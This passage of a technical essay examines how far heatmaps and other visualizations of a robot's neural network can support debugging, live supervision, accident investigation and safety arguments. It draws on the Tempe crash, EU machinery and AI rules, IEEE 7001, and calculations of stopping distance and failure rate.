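A visualization of a network's processing can support four kinds of safety work, but a visualization good enough for the first kind can be useless for the last.

| Use | What the picture has to support | Standard it has to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in development | A guess that engineers will test next | Right often enough to save them time |
| Live supervision | A decision to stop the robot | Ready, readable and right in the time left |
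| Investigating an accident | A statement about one past decision | Reproducible from records and tested against rival explanations |
| Arguing before deployment that a robot is safe enough | A claim about situations nobody has tested | A limit on how often the robot will fail |

Visualizations are easiest to use as evidence during development. When Grad-CAM highlighted a red ball on the humanoid robot NICO's table, the map only had to suggest a possible cause, because training runs with and without the ball could test it. A misleading map at this stage wastes an afternoon, provided that someone runs the test.

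### Supervising a moving robot

Suppose a car is traveling at 50 km/h (13.9 meters per second) when a pedestrian steps into the road 30 meters ahead. A computer takes 0.2 seconds to produce a heatmap, and the safety driver takes 1 second to read it and 0.5 seconds to brake. With speed $v$, total delay $t$ and deceleration $b$, the car stops after

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

With firm braking of 7 m/s², the second term is 13.8 meters. The first term depends on what happens before the brakes engage:

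| Who brakes | Delay | Distance to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic system | 0.2 s | 16.6 m |
| A driver watching the road | 1.0 s | 27.7 m |
| A driver who reads the heatmap first | 1.7 s | 37.4 m |
| A driver who waits 3 seconds for integrated gradients | 4.5 s | 76.3 m |

Only the first two stop in time. The delays are round numbers, and one second is optimistic for reading a heatmap. In Wang and colleagues' driving simulator, drivers who took over had an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. Even the fast heatmap's extra 0.7 seconds would have used more than half of that margin.

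A supervisor has more time to stop a slower robot. A hand moving at 10 centimeters per second covers 17 centimeters in 1.7 seconds, so a supervisor might still stop the arm before it closes on the soup. The display could also come before the movement, for example if the arm shows its written subtask and waits for approval. Either way, the relevant evidence is a trial measuring how many dangerous movements people miss and how many safe ones they stop.

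### What an investigator needs on record

To make a heatmap after an accident, an investigator reruns the policy on the inputs it received at the time. This works only if the robot saved everything that went into the decision.

| Record | What may remain unknowable without it |
|---|---|
| Images, lidar scans and joint positions, exactly as the network received them | Which inputs influenced the action |
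| The full text input, including any fixed wording around the instruction | Whether the robot received "milk" and ignored it, or never received it |
| The policy's weights and version, and the code that prepares its inputs | Whether a map describes the policy in the accident or a later update |
| The random seed or starting noise | Which of several possible movements the policy computed, and why that one |
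| Anything carried over from earlier steps, such as a subtask or an unfinished chunk of movements | Whether the mistake began earlier |
| The policy's output, any backup system's commands and the motors' actual positions | Whether the policy, the backup or the hardware was responsible |
| Activations from at least a few layers | What a probe would have read, if an exact rerun is impossible |

Saving all the activations is rarely practical. OpenVLA's language model has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. The 256 image patches alone produce about 34 million numbers per decision, or 67 megabytes at two bytes each. At six decisions a second, an hour of work would fill almost 1.5 terabytes. The camera image behind each decision takes up only 150 kilobytes uncompressed, so saving the inputs and recomputing the activations takes far less storage.

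Recomputed values can differ slightly from the originals because graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order. The investigator should first check that the rerun produces the recorded action. If it doesn't, the heatmap may describe a decision the robot never made.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modeled on aircraft flight recorders. Like them, it would overwrite its oldest records. A flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's event recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds and so could miss the start of a long mistake.

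*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft specification for recording a robot's operation. It has fields for camera frames, sound, text commands, the positions the software requested and the motors reached, and a code for each decision with a reason. Almost all fields are optional. An operational record must contain only its size, the date and time, and a checksum (a number that reveals damaged data). The draft has no field for a random seed or activations, though manufacturers can add their own fields. It also stores camera frames as compressed JPEG files, which may differ from what the network received.

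The field for a reason is harder to fill in. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argued that a record of a robot's internal ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a program that follows written rules, but a VLA model's internal record would consist of activations. An investigator would still have to work out what they represented and whether they caused the arm to move.

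*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) describes TRACE, a decision system that records its reasons as it runs. In one simulated scene, a warehouse robot stopped for a worker 1.5 meters away. TRACE logged the distance and a collision risk of 0.70, along with a note that the robot would have slowed down instead of stopping if the worker had been at least 2 meters away. By Temel's measure, 98.1% of 500 simulated decisions were reconstructable. But a decision passes if the log contains an action, some alternatives and a rationale, and the measure doesn't check whether the rationale is true.

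Even these compact records can take up a lot of storage. Temel estimates 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision. At that size, 100,000 robots making ten decisions a second would produce more than 30 petabytes in six months before compression.

Logs are also only part of an investigation. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident in which a volunteer wore a robotic exoskeleton. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, and compared their accounts with the black box data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it.

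### The fatal crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and published its report in 2019. The software had logged each object it detected and how it classified that object, which gave investigators this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
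|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | Recognized that a collision was likely, and began a one-second pause before acting |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow down |

Investigators needed both the log and knowledge of how the software worked to explain why the car failed to predict her path for so long. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Its designers also hadn't provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second pause because the system produced false alarms.

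Other records showed why the safety driver didn't step in. In video from inside the car, she looked down repeatedly, and data from a streaming service indicated that a show was playing on her phone. The Board named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Uber also ran revised software on the recorded sensor data, and the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

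The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* criticizes the simple event recorders in driverless cars for showing only what went wrong, not why. The Tempe crash could be explained well without any picture of a network's internal processing. A heatmap might have helped explain why the classification kept changing, but engineers didn't need to know that to stop the system from discarding positions.

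The same approach would work less well with a VLA model, which has no list of classified objects to log. Investigators would have the images and the movements, and would have to use masking tests, probes and activation injection to reconstruct how the model got from one to the other.

### What the rules require in December 2026

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which covers robot arms, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). From then, manufacturers of autonomous machines whose behavior can evolve will have to make it possible to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" and to keep the data for a year.

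This duty applies only to software that performs a safety function, such as a detector that stops the arm when a person comes near, so the policy that chooses between soup and milk may fall outside it. The records serve "exclusively" to show national authorities, on request, that the machine meets the rules, so this provision doesn't give an injured worker access to them. It also doesn't specify a format or mention activations.

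Another provision comes closer to requiring an explanation, because such a machine must, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators, including "what it is going to do and why". A screen that reads "Stopping: person within two meters" could meet this requirement without showing the machine's internal processing. The message must be comprehensible, but the provision sets no test of whether the stated reason is the real one. Under the same list, manufacturers are to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which counts against asking someone to watch heatmaps for long periods.

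The EU's AI Act sets broader requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. As Temel summarizes them, Article 12 requires logs that make the system's functioning traceable, Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret its output, and Article 14 requires that the people overseeing it can understand and override it. Article 14 also mentions available interpretation tools and the danger of relying too much on the system. A manufacturer could offer a heatmap as an interpretation tool but doesn't have to.

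These three articles don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also provided that they would not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP points out that how much robot makers will have to do depends on wording that the Commission has not yet adopted. Cars already fell under separate vehicle rules.

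Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organization uses one of the listed high-risk systems to make a decision about them, such as rejecting a job application. The explanation covers the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems start only in December 2027, so its practical effect before then is doubtful. The Commission isn't required to carry it over into the machinery rules, and someone hit by a robot arm would have trouble showing that the article covers the accident.

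The technical standard IEEE 7001 treats transparency as something an assessor can measure. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, published it on 4 March 2022 and lists it as active (IEEE, 2022). It binds a manufacturer only if a law or contract requires compliance or the manufacturer chooses to comply.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) describes the draft standard, which defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At each level, the assessor checks whether a stated property is present. Certifiers need test documents at the lowest level and may need source code and the origin of the training data at higher ones. Investigators should ideally have details of the internal decision-making process. The upper levels deliberately go beyond common practice, but the standard specifies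 properties rather than methods, so it doesn't prescribe heatmaps or attention maps.

Its definition of transparency is stricter than either law's in one respect, because it requires the information to be honest and "relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behavior". A heatmap that stays the same when someone scrambles the network's weights would have difficulty meeting that definition, however clear it looks.

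### Why explained examples don't limit the failure rate

Suppose a company wants to use the arm in a shop and shows reviewers 200 successful grasps, each with a heatmap that highlights the right carton. Assume that every map is faithful and that the grasps are a random sample of the arm's future work. If the arm fails at a rate $p$, the chance of 200 successes in a row is

$$(1-p)^{200}$$

If the robot failed on $p = 1.5\%$ of grasps, it would still have about a 5% chance of completing 200 in a row without a failure. At the usual 95% confidence, the sample therefore rules out only failure rates above 1.5%. After $n$ successes in a row, the limit is roughly $3/n$, so ruling out failure rates above one in a million takes about three million grasps without a failure.

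This calculation does not use the heatmaps, which describe only how the policy handled the 200 grasps in the sample. To get a lower limit from them, the company would have to show that the policy decides the same way in unsampled grasps. Networks can change what they rely on from one frame to the next, as a steering network apparently did when a lane marking disappeared. Real samples are also rarely random, because engineers tend to record the situations they thought of, and accidents often happen in situations they didn't.

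Engineers don't need to test a bridge with every possible truck, because they understand the forces in it well enough to calculate what it will bear. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue similarly that people using AI in science and engineering can predict a model's behavior in new conditions only if they identify the mechanism behind it. They count certification among the uses of explanation, but warn that explanations can be illusory and need validation themselves.

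The reply would succeed if someone could describe a policy's whole mechanism and prove what it does across a range of inputs. Current visualizations are far from doing this. A heatmap's scores can be uninformative even about nearby inputs. Sparse autoencoders cover more than one decision, but their features can leave out information that the robot needs, as Jin and colleagues found with OpenVLA. A safety argument built on those features would leave out the same information.

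Visualizations are much more useful for refuting a safety claim than for supporting one. If masking tests show that an arm plans the same movement whether or not the camera shows a person's hand in its way, that one case is enough reason for reviewers to refuse approval, even after 200 successful grasps. No number of reassuring visualizations can establish that such cases do not exist.

### Useful approximation or false assurance?

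Some philosophers defend explanations that only approximate a model's processing. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that human experts' explanations also often don't match how they reached a judgment, yet people rely on them. It argues that an approximate explanation can still help doctors predict how a system's output will change with its input. It also cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they had heatmaps. Experts with such explanations were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

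Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, takes the opposite view on language models used in public institutions. Tiny changes in the input can produce a very different explanation of the same output. A person who disputes the explanation is disputing another procedure's approximation of the model's reasoning, not the reasoning itself. A list of influential inputs also doesn't show whether the decision was defensible. Leonelli concludes that an unstable explanation is worse than none because it gives a false impression of transparency. She proposes building explicit, inspectable reasoning into the system from the start.

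Hatherley and colleagues also discuss a more general objection by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model. This objection doesn't apply to the statements that safety work needs. For example, "Hiding the carton moved the planned hand position by six centimeters" can be exactly true of a policy with seven billion weights without reproducing the policy.

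Leonelli's point about approximations applies to methods that fit a simpler model to the original's behavior, but less so to gradients and masking tests, which use the original model. The other objections are harder to answer. An investigator can partly address instability by recomputing a map for slightly altered inputs and reporting how much it changes. A heatmap cannot establish whether braking for a plastic bag was defensible.

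Much of this disagreement arises because people have different uses in mind. Radiologists usually have time to study an image, can examine it themselves, and can learn over many cases when the AI is unreliable. The defense applies well to an engineer debugging a robot, who is in a similar position, but poorly to a safety driver with a second to react. It hardly applies at all to an argument for deployment, where the worry about false assurance is strongest. A reviewer who accepts 200 convincing maps in place of further tests may feel more certain despite having less evidence than the tests would have provided.

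### Testing, runtime limits and backup systems

Testing provides the most important evidence for a deployment argument, a measured failure rate, but only for conditions like those tested. Runtime limits work without any explanation of the robot's behavior. If a motor controller keeps an arm below a certain speed and inside a fenced area, the arm can't strike someone outside the fence, whatever its policy computes. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires such limits for autonomous machines, which must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". It also requires manufacturers to first remove hazards or reduce them by design, then add protective measures, and only then inform users about the remaining risks. A display that warns a supervisor belongs mostly to the last step.

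An independent backup can reduce the risk much further. Suppose a policy chooses a dangerous movement once in 1,000 tasks and the backup fails to stop such a movement once in 1,000 times. If the failures are unrelated, both happen together once in a million tasks. But suppose a tenth of the policy's dangerous choices come from glare in a camera that the backup also depends on, and the glare always disables the backup. The combined rate is then

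$$0.001 \times (0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.001) \approx 0.0001$$

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse. Masking can help find this kind of shared weakness. If hiding one camera's image makes both the policy and the backup miss a person, they aren't independent, and engineers can give the backup another sensor.

A backup also has to be switched on, and in Tempe, Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. Even a working backup can hide a fault, as emergency braking did in Motional's cyclist case until CW-Net's display prompted the team to look further. Temel notes that backup controllers and programs that check a robot against fixed limits can detect a violation but don't record why the robot came close to one. Each time a backup stops the robot, engineers still need to find out what the policy got wrong, and an imperfect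 heatmap is a reasonable place to start.
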